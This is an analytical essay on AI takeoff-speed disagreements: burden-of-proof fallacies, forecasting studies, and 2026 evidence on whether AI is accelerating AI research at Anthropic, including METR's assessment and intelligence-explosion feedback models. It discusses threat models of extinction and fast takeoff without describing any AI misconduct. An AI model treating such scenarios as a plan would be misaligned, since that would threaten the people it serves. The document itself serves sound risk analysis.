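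Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics put the claim that AI would kill everyone in this category, because humanity had already survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group put there the claim that humanity would go on surviving alongside something smarter than itself.

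A concerned participant with the alias Teshi called these two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". Someone who reasons by default-success lists what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies the probabilities. If there are five steps, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk of extinction is about 3%. Someone who reasons by default-failure lists what would have to go right for humanity to survive. With five steps at 50% each, the chance of survival is about 3%, so the risk of extinction is about 97%.

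Both calculations use the same numbers, but any possibility left off a list counts towards the default. The sceptic may have missed other routes to disaster, and the concerned person may have missed other routes to safety. People could check for this by making both lists. If one list gives a 3% chance of extinction and the other gives a 3% chance of survival, neither list accounts for the remaining 94%.

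The groups also differed in how much they trusted arguments with many steps. Sceptics doubted that such arguments could predict events in a complicated world, and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The concerned participants gave more weight to theory because they thought past cases were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI.

In an online discussion of the study, one commenter said the burden of proof was on the concerned side because nobody has ever built superintelligence or a technology that could kill everyone. Sceptics can point to this historical record, the commenter argued, but people who predict a departure from it need a model that explains why the future will be different. The commenter suggested that the concerned group may therefore rely on long theoretical arguments because its position requires them, rather than because its members like such arguments.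 Another commenter agreed that this was probably the explanation, but said that long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong and that nobody should get credit for defending a difficult position well.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because the sceptics in this study also predicted a departure from the historical record. They thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, and then expected humans to stay in charge for another 350 years. That forecast also needs a model, and the historical record can't supply one because machines have never been better than people at almost everything.

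The commenters also disagreed about what it means that the sceptics hardly changed their views. The organisers had chosen them partly for their scepticism, so failing to persuade them is weaker evidence against the concerned group's arguments than failing to persuade randomly chosen forecasters would be. But the forecasters in the 2022 tournament were not chosen for scepticism, and they hardly changed their views either.

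Some sceptics took the risk seriously despite their low estimates. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance and a 25% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity, since both were "too damn high". This view concerns the burden of proof for taking action, so a sceptic could hold it and still think the concerned group had failed to prove its case. But it holds only for precautions with a decision threshold below 1%, which probably include many cheap safety measures but may not include a long halt to AI development.

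### What podcast guests leave unsaid

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series that often covers AI, in episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. It used language models to break down each guest's argument into premises and conclusions. Two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI.

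About 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the models had inferred. Speakers left out fewer than 10% of their factual claims and forecasts, about a third of their causal claims, and more than 40% of their value judgements.

An unstated premise may be sound. For example, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI, did not state his premise that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely, but few people would dispute it. An unstated premise can also be a default assumption, such as that new technologies take decades to change society. A listener with a different default may then reject the conclusion without noticing which premise they disagree with.

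Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises on average (5.85) than optimistic (5.47) or neutral ones (5.33). Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists on the podcast may have felt compelled to argue at greater length. That would fit the idea that pessimists carry the burden of proof in public, because people who expect a challenge tend to give more reasons.

The difference is less than half a premise, though, and it could have other causes. Predicting a disaster may take more steps than denying one, regardless of who has the burden of proof. The host may have asked pessimists more questions, or the models may have filled in more gaps in their arguments. Researchers could test the burden-of-proof explanation by studying speakers whose audience already expects disaster. If optimists used more premises there, the burden of proof would be a likely cause, but if pessimists still used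 more, the cause would more probably be the content of their arguments.

The study also compared optimists and pessimists about existential risk in pairs to find where their reasoning conflicted. About 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present or past facts, and 11% values. The two sides mostly want the same outcome but disagree about how AI will develop.

Takeoff speed was central to one pair's disagreement. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would give safety measures time to keep up. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves. The analysis traced four of their other disagreements to this one. Even if they had agreed on takeoff speed, they would still have had to settle whether humanity could recover from a failure. LeCun thinks a large number of well-behaved AI systems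 would make recovery possible.

All these results come from a single podcast whose host chose the guests, and another podcast might have produced different results. The models also worked from summaries written by models. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against the same summaries. They accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented, but they could have missed mistakes in the summaries themselves.

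### When an intuition is evidence

An intuition is evidence for a claim if people are more likely to have it when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose an experienced engineer has a bad feeling before 80% of the rocket launches that fail and before 20% of those that succeed. The feeling has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it should raise a 10% chance of failure to about 31%, even if the engineer can't explain it. But anyone who relies on the feeling this way needs to know those percentages, which come from a record of many launches with known results.

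Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI takeoffs. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-term questions, which stayed open for an average of 214 days in one large forecasting project. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades. Even over a few years, both superforecasters and experts have underestimated AI progress.

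The lack of feedback may also affect how people reason. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the stalemate in the 2022 tournament is less puzzling if participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, with little risk of soon being proved wrong, than if they were carefully weighing the evidence. In support, they report that people strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The pattern of forecasts is only weak support, because someone who sincerely expected AI to become dangerous in a few decades would produce it too. The argument also applies to sceptics, since a forecast of 0.1% for 2100 is just as unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

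Quick intuitions about such questions can also be a poor guide to what people think on reflection. In the 2023 project, the organisers asked how high the risk would be if AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their median answer was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a more detailed version, it was 17%, below the 25% they had given without any such incidents. Some may have reasoned that early disasters would provoke a strong response.

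Other intuitions come from a default and add no new evidence. Suppose a sceptic gives a fast takeoff a 5% chance because technologies usually improve gradually. A takeoff in weeks also seems absurd to them, and they treat that reaction as further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/4, which lowers their estimate to about 1.3%. But if it seems absurd only because technologies usually improve gradually, they have counted the same history twice and should have stayed at 5%. Someone on the other side can make the same mistake by starting at 50% because humans advanced far faster than other species, then moving to 80% because it seems obvious that a smarter machine would improve very quickly.

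Lohn's approach in the CSET brief is to judge the evidence for a risk separately from the evidence against it. This can expose a default assumption, because someone who is confident but can offer little evidence either way must be basing that confidence on something other than evidence.

Another test of an intuition is whether the person would feel differently if the opposite outcome were coming. A person who has lived through decades of steady economic growth would probably find an intelligence explosion absurd whether or not one was about to happen, so the feeling has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An engineer's sense that improvements to an AI system are getting harder to find is more useful, because it would probably be different if they were getting easier, and because the engineer learns within months whether it was right.

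## How the burden is shifted during an argument

People can protect a shaky intuition by making the other side prove its case. The demand may be fair, since the other side may be making the more surprising claim. But in disputes about advanced AI, people keep using the same few moves to shift the burden of proof without giving anyone a reason to change their mind. Many of the clearest examples concern how dangerous AI is or when it will arrive, but the same moves work in arguments about takeoff speed.

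### Treating uncertainty as safety

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that nobody can predict the long-run effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including human extinction, is only a distant possibility. He warned that people who keep arguing about the future tend to talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than all the ways a society might hold together. He concluded that we should "take the plunge".

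Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would be no reason to think it harmless.

Alexander considered three possible improvements to Cowen's argument. The first was that extinction is unlikely because none of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed everyone. Alexander countered that more intelligent human species have always wiped out their predecessors, which leads to "reference class tennis", where each side keeps offering comparisons that favor its own view. The second was that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. By that reasoning, anyone could lower the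 estimated risk from the starship by thinking of more harmless reasons for its visit. The third was that a claim counts as false until somebody proves it. Alexander compared this to doctors who, early in the COVID-19 outbreak, said there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people and treated that as a reason to relax.

Alexander is right about the fallacy but not entirely fair to Cowen, who supports AI safety research and has funded some of it. In a separate argument, Cowen imagined a critic asking whether you would board a plane if you were radically uncertain that it could land. He answered that we can't stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, and without AI we may get nothing in return for the upheaval. This shows at most that society can't avoid change. It could still develop AI faster or slower, and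 uncertainty alone doesn't favor either.

The critic's question about the plane contains the opposite mistake, which is to treat uncertainty as doom. Refusing to board is sensible because planes nearly always land safely, so a doubtful one probably has something wrong with it, and because staying at home costs little. Neither is true of AI. Uncertainty should make confident people on both sides more moderate. Suppose two people put the chance of a fast takeoff at 1% and 90%, but each has only 80% trust in their own reasoning and would otherwise say 20%. Their estimates should then be:

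0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

Ignorance sometimes justifies a low estimate. As Alexander says, if there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, it probably doesn't, because most things don't. A gradualist can argue the same way about takeoff, but has to defend the base rate.

### Claiming the null hypothesis

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström uses the word "vulgopopperian" for people who misapply the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. A vulgopopperian sees a similar asymmetry in every dispute, puts nearly the whole burden of proof on the hypothesis they dislike, and takes their own for granted until someone conclusively disproves it.

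Two of Häggström's colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, gave a seminar attacking his book on emerging technologies and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. All three seemed to agree that superintelligence was possible in principle, so the question was whether human technology could achieve it by 2100. By Häggström's account, his colleagues assumed that it could not and dismissed all evidence to the contrary as showing a "mere logical possibility". They thought that mentioning a potential complication was enough to rule out one proposal, which was to scan a human brain and copy its structure onto faster hardware.

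Häggström then invented an opponent who does the reverse, arguing that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a concrete obstacle, such as a proof that only a hopelessly long search could find the right design. The opponent assumes that superintelligence is coming until someone produces that obstacle. This default is just as arbitrary as theirs. Demanding conclusive disproof is especially unhelpful for takeoff speed, because only a fast takeoff could conclusively disprove a forecast of a gradual one, and by then it would be too late for the forecast to be useful.

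Someone later asked Dubhashi whether even a small chance of superintelligence might deserve attention, given the stakes. He answered that he and Lappin also ignored the chance of a black hole forming at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and destroying the world. Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments that the risk at CERN was small, and that nobody had done the same for AI. His reply implies that it is fair to presume safety when people have done the work to support that presumption, as they had for CERN.

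A reader of Astral Codex Ten used the term "null hypothesis football" for arguments in which one side assumes there is no risk until someone shows otherwise, and the other assumes there is a risk until someone shows that AI is safe. Hanson largely avoided this by saying which discoveries would change his mind, all of which could be made before a takeoff.

### Demanding rigour from one side

In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) argued that people who expect AI to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case. He complained that they had not produced a single model of the danger in about twenty years, while people worried about pandemics or climate change have many models, which researchers test against data. Some of his critics pointed to quantitative work such as Davidson's on takeoff speed and Roodman's on economic growth. But Cowen had a point, because those models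 describe a transformed economy and don't explain how AI would kill anyone.

Cowen's own forecasts did not meet this standard either. In his earlier post he expected the good effects of radical technological change to considerably outweigh the bad ones, and thought AI might extend American dominance, but he offered no model to support either claim. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, nobody can foresee the good ones. Cowen could reply that the worriers need a stronger case because they want governments to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable burden to place on action, like the one Narayanan and Kapoor defend, but it doesn't make his optimistic forecast more likely to be true.

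In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety podcast interview recorded in October 2025, Thorstad held both sides to the same standard, saying they should write serious papers and submit them to peer review. He was frustrated that others kept asking him to respond to forum posts and online chats. His standard is fair, but it limits what his criticism can show. He chose to criticise the singularity hypothesis because it was the only argument for extreme risk that scholars had developed enough to merit a response, though he thought it was already losing popularity. Refuting it does little to answer newer arguments that nobody had yet published in a journal.

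### Defending a weaker claim

Thorstad also accuses his opponents of retreating. He said in the interview that when he attacks the singularity hypothesis, some of them reply that they only meant a "weak" version, in which AI keeps improving until it reaches human level. Its growth need not accelerate or take it orders of magnitude beyond people. Thorstad doesn't object to people making this claim, but he says it is an entirely different one and needs its own discussion. He cites a 2012 anthology whose editors defined a singularity by accelerating growth that leads to a fundamental break in human history.

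Moving to a weaker claim is often the right response to good criticism. It becomes a trick when people return to the strong claim as soon as they need it. In an example Thorstad describes, some people tell him they can worry about extinction without the singularity hypothesis. But they also believe in a "time of perils", in which the risk of extinction is 10% or 20% this century and then falls by four or five orders of magnitude. When he asks why it would fall so far, they say that AI will quickly become intelligent enough to remove the other dangers.

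The case for putting the distant future first depends heavily on whether the risk of extinction falls after this century. If the risk stayed at 20% in every century, humanity could expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing this century's risk would add only one. If the risk fell to two in a million after this century, removing this century's risk would add about 100,000 centuries. People who give up the singularity hypothesis therefore need another reason to expect such a fall, or they lose much of their case.

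Some readers of Thorstad's paper make the opposite complaint, that he fails to distinguish a fast takeoff from a slower one in which growth still accelerates. They argue that standard economic models predict accelerating growth if AI can do most useful work and the economy can keep turning its output into more AI workers, even if new ideas get harder to find. One of them would use "singularity" for an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade, which takes growth of about 26% a year, or a doubling every three years. People might remain firmly in control throughout. Thorstad answered that his paper was about machine intelligence, not the economy, and that a jump to a higher growth rate is different from a growth rate that keeps rising.

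An argument can allow for a slower takeoff without weakening its conclusion. Chalmers allowed decades for each step of his argument in 2010, but he was still arguing that machines would become far more intelligent than any person. A tenfold larger economy wouldn't show that such machines were coming. Someone who weakens a claim should say which of its conclusions they are giving up.

### Changing the measure

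In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He acknowledged that robots were not yet walking the streets, but said AI was already smarter than people in many ways and could greatly increase their output.

People on an online forum argued about the same question that year. One thought a takeoff had begun because AI was making programmers and mathematicians more productive, even though it had not reached the human level once supposed to mark the start. Another replied that Christiano had expected the world to be changing dramatically before the most powerful AI arrived, and that there was no sign of this in world output.

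Bostrom dates the start of a takeoff from human-level AI, while Davidson dates it from well before that. Christiano's test gives no starting date, because it only compares when two doublings of world output occur. Someone who expected nothing dramatic and was wrong by one measure can therefore claim to have been right by another.

The word "singularity" causes similar trouble. Fortune (2026) reported in July that comments by Altman and Elon Musk had renewed attention to the term, and described Kurzweil's prediction that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. Someone could think that prediction is absurd and still expect the accelerating growth that Thorstad doubts.

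Forecasters may have good reasons to change the measure, but they should do it openly. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* explicitly disputes Christiano's use of world output. One reason to agree is that AI can improve steadily for years before it makes up enough of the economy to affect the total, as *a slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology because "AGI" and "superintelligence" are slippery terms, but grants that economic output is important too. A forecaster shouldn't use the new measure to rescue a prediction that failed by the old one.

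### From "not disproved" to "likely"

In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) found some logic in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments about extinction. But he complained that people often discussed those arguments as if they showed that terrible outcomes were likely, when they showed only that such outcomes were possible. He did expect AI to advance quickly, with human-level AI within one or two decades and a world-transforming change well under 16 years after that.

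People can easily slide from "possible" to "likely" over a long argument. A listener who agrees that each of four steps is quite possible, given the ones before it, may think the disaster at the end is quite possible too. But if each step has a 30% chance, the chance of the disaster is less than 1%.

A commenter on Alexander's post on Cowen asked whether there was evidence that minds could not be as far above ours as ours are above animals'. Another reader replied, in parody, that a fleet of Vogon warships, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, might be on its way to demolish the Earth, and that advanced AI might be our only hope. Nobody has evidence against that either. The parody is a good answer to anyone who treats a lack of disproof as support. It doesn't show that superintelligence is as unlikely as the Vogons, and a sceptic who concludes that it is makes the opposite mistake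 of treating "not proved" as "false".

A possibility can be enough to justify attention. As Goertzel describes Bostrom's reasoning, superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI fairly soon and would probably end terribly without special precautions, so even a 1% chance that human-level AI is near would be a major risk. This reasoning is fair because it concludes only that people should take the danger seriously, but both of its claims about what would probably happen need evidence.

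### An argument in which the burden moves four times

Mara and Tom are discussing whether AI companies should do anything about a fast takeoff. Mara says that once AI can do AI research, it could speed up its own improvement, and she asks Tom what would stop it. She has given a reason, so Tom now has a burden on speech, which means he owes her a reply.

Tom says that experiments need chips and that chip factories take years to build. He adds that technology nearly always improves gradually, so Mara is the one making an extraordinary claim. This shifts the burden to Mara, and it concerns belief, because Tom is telling her to overcome a low prior. That is fair if he can say how low the prior is and which technologies he based it on.

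Instead of answering the point about chips, Mara says that a fast takeoff could do irreversible harm, so companies should stop work until Tom can show that it won't happen. This gives Tom the burden of proof on whether companies should continue. High stakes can justify precautions, but they don't affect the supply of chips, and Mara hasn't considered the downsides of stopping.

Tom replies that Mara hasn't proved a fast takeoff is coming, so companies don't even need to prepare for one. Mara now has to justify taking action, and Tom has set the standard of proof at certainty without saying so. By that standard, nobody would insure a house without proof that it was going to burn down. The burden has now moved four times, and neither of them has returned to the objection about chips, the only one that evidence might settle.

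Mara and Tom would get further if each stated the claim, the measure, their prior and the evidence that would change it. Suppose they define a fast takeoff as one in which AI goes from matching people at every cognitive task to far surpassing them within six months. Mara gives this a 20% chance, mainly because of how far humans surpassed other animals, and Tom gives it 2%, based on a list of past technologies. They then agree on a test in which an AI company doubles the AI labour in its research without adding chips. Both think a large speed-up in research would be three times as probable if a fast takeoff is coming as if it isn't, and a small one would be three times as probable if it isn't coming as if it is.

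| | Chance of a fast takeoff now | After a large speed-up | After a small speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 20% | 43% | 8% |
| Tom | 2% | 6% | 0.7% |

In the earlier example where half of fast takeoffs would end in disaster, preparing was worthwhile if a fast takeoff was at least 4% likely, and halting was worthwhile if it was at least 80% likely. If Mara and Tom accept those figures, Tom had a sound reason to oppose preparation but never gave it. A large speed-up would persuade him to agree with Mara about preparing. Neither result would bring either person's estimate of a fast takeoff close to 80%, so they can stop arguing about a halt and find out how much the chips matter.

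## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Nobody has publicly run the test that Mara and Tom agreed on, in which a company doubles the AI labour in its research without adding chips. But AI now does much of the work at the companies that develop it. In 2026, Anthropic published figures about its own research and let outside evaluators examine it. The figures and the outside evaluation are the most direct evidence so far on whether AI speeds up its own development, but they are easy to misread.

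### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Engineers also contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Both figures measure the quantity of code, so a line of code for a throwaway chart counts as much as a line in the program that trains the next model.

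Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a broader measure, the share of AI research and development done by AI itself. Using ratings by its own models, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The models may rate their own contribution inaccurately, but a constant bias would not explain such a rapid rise. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone who expects general AI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI automates more than half of AI research.

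However, AI's share of the work doesn't determine how much it speeds up research. Suppose a team finishes 100 research tasks a month, and has AI do 35 extra tasks that nobody would have bothered with otherwise. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but if the extra tasks are worthless, research is no faster. Suppose instead that AI takes over 26 of the original 100 tasks and finishes them instantly. If all the tasks used to take equally long, people have 74% as much to do, and research goes about 1.35 times as fast. AI can also speed up research without leading any tasks, by helping people with their own.

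Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, tried to work out a speed-up from the amount of code. The note uses an earlier figure, from the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's contributors produced 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In the simplest version, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and writing:

Output = code<sup>β</sup> × other work<sup>1−β</sup>

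Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is a half and AI helps only with code, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI does not supply. Kwa uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that the pace of research rises with labour to the power of 0.55. The speed-up is therefore 2.8<sup>0.55</sup>, or roughly 1.8 times.

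Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with some of this, and Kwa lists several reasons the estimate could be too high. AI may write longer code for the same job, and researchers may produce a lot of code they barely need. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI.

Kwa's method is also less precise for the newer figure. Writing 8 times as much code implies 2.75 times the output if extra code is useful only alongside more of the other work, and 2.91 times if code can easily replace that work. For 45 times as much code, the same assumptions give 3.7 and 12 times the output. A larger increase in code therefore makes it harder to estimate how much faster researchers work, unless one also knows how they now spend their time.

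Asking programmers how much AI speeds them up is not much better. In the same METR experiment that counted lines of code, the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In a survey by METR (2026), participants said that AI had made their work a median of 3 times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

### How much faster progress has become

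The best public evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed roughly fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress with an index that combines scores on many tests of AI ability. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

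METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the present acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores put the current pace at 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and including models from all developers puts it at 1.4 times. The index covers well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may be slower.

Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so readers cannot check it. The company's public account was also less alarming than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. In private, the company put its central estimate just below twofold and thought the true figure could plausibly be above that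 threshold.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, objects that the acceleration may have nothing to do with AI doing research. The comment points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Each company would then have sped up once, instead of the whole field speeding up twice.

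This explanation fits the public scores well, as well as METR's finding that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. METR thinks AI is the main reason progress is still fast, but its reasons are among the redacted evidence. Another commenter, dprkay (2026), replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they fit quite well with a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Scores from a few more models should help to distinguish these explanations, because progress would stay at its new pace after a one-off improvement in training but would speed up further if a feedback loop were growing stronger.

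Even if AI research caused the acceleration, AI labour may account for a smaller share of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. This experiment compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as a cause. When Tadepalli includes it, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

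If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI has multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If AI caused 45% of the increase, it has multiplied the pace by only about 1.3. Tadepalli's argument weakens the case for an explosion driven by software alone, but it is less reassuring to anyone who expects AI companies to keep buying chips.

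### Whether the feedback is strong enough to accelerate

AI could double the pace of research and then stop making it any faster. Whether acceleration continues depends on the returns to research, which Ord's growth equation represents by r. Researchers at Forethought use the same letter for a slightly different quantity, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the research effort behind it doubles. In the model of research that Ord uses, where λ measures the benefit of extra researchers and β the rising difficulty of new ideas, the two are:

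Ord's r = 1 + λ − β

Forethought's r = λ / β

Both versions of r are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, for example, Ord's r is 1.3 and Forethought's is 1.75. Anyone comparing estimates of r needs to know which definition each author uses.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared past gains in algorithmic efficiency with the growth of the research effort that produced them. They thought it quite plausible that r was above 1. In a follow-up, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of about 1.2. If r is spread evenly on a log scale across that range, it has about a 58% chance of being above 1. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that fully automated research would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year,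 and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

The range is too wide to support either default. It comes from a few past cases in which people did the research and computing power was also growing, so nobody has seen what happens when labour grows and computing power does not.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. In one version of their model, labour replaces computing power fairly easily, and an intelligence explosion could continue without more chips. In the other, research needs both, and a shortage of chips would slow it down.

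The two versions differ in what counts as an experiment. If researchers can learn what they need from small tests, a fixed stock of chips is enough for many experiments. If they have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, the same chips allow fewer useful experiments as models grow. The history of the four companies can't show which version is right, because their labour and computing power mostly grew together.

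Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what the new evidence adds. He breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The loop accelerates if the effects of the three stages, multiplied together, come to more than 1. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability doubles research labour twice, each doubling of labour adds 0.55 of a doubling to total effort, and each doubling of effort doubles capability once:

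2 × 0.55 × 1 = 1.1

Progress would then accelerate. If a chip shortage lowered the middle figure to 0.4, the product would be 0.8 and the acceleration would fade.

Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate improvement in AI recently produced a lot more research labour. He has learned less about the middle stage. A doubling of the pace from extra labour means that chips are not yet a severe bottleneck, but they could become one later. He now considers it much more likely that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more likely that full automation would lead to an intelligence explosion.

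Some of the disagreement about bottlenecks shows up in estimates of how much faster researchers have to work for AI progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates about ten times faster. Progress comes from better algorithms and bigger training runs. If each used to contribute half and training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Discovering algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. The increase from nine to about ten allows for ideas having become harder to find during months of faster progress.

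Other estimates vary widely. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives two estimates besides Anthropic's.

| Estimate | Researcher speed-up needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
| AI Futures Project model, as Redwood Research reads it | About 8 times |
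| Cotra | Perhaps 10 times |
| Anthropic, earlier in 2026 | Perhaps 40 times |

A high estimate means labour alone does little and the feedback is weak. If METR is right that progress has already roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, the highest estimate is hard to defend. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report working about 12 times as fast with its internal models, which is close to her estimate. But such reports have been wrong before, and if Tadepalli is right about computing power, less labour would be needed.

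### What the economy shows

Little of this is visible in economic growth so far. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% over the year, a growth rate at the low end of its range for the past two years. At 4.3% a year, an economy would double in about 16 years. Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff requires world output to double in four years, which means growth of about 19% a year.

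Ordinary growth today is poor evidence for a gradual takeoff. The longer growth stays near 4% while AI research speeds up, the less time is left for a four-year doubling to finish before the first one-year doubling, and the more likely it becomes that the takeoff, if it comes, will count as fast by Christiano's test. Sceptics can fairly point out that a machine that makes researchers ten times as fast should have visible effects somewhere, and low growth does support people who expect no takeoff for a long time. But it weakens the case of gradualists who expect one soon.

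The revenue of AI companies has grown much faster than the economy. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined growth sped up mainly because Anthropic, which had been growing about 10-fold a year compared with OpenAI's 3- or 4-fold, became a larger part of the total.

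A total can grow at a rising rate even when each of its parts grows at a constant rate. If one company has revenue of 90 that triples every year, and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year and about 5-fold in the second. The same thing can happen when researchers combine AI models from several developers in one graph, or several industries in one measure of output. Anyone who cites a rising growth rate as a sign of feedback should first check whether the growth rates of the parts are rising too.

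### What forecasters got wrong

Most recent forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July.

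The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern in 2025 when it scored the near-term questions from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Christiano and Yudkowsky had also bet on this event, so the result counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favour.

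These mistakes are strong evidence against long timelines, but only some of them are evidence against the gradual default, because a forecaster can get the pace of progress wrong and still be right that it is steady. Todd, for example, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Steady progress could explain even a gap this large. A score of 32% means odds of about 1 to 2 of solving a problem, and 94% means odds of about 16 to 1, which are about 33 times higher. If the odds had been rising steadily by a factor of 33 a year, Todd's forecast would have been about a year late.

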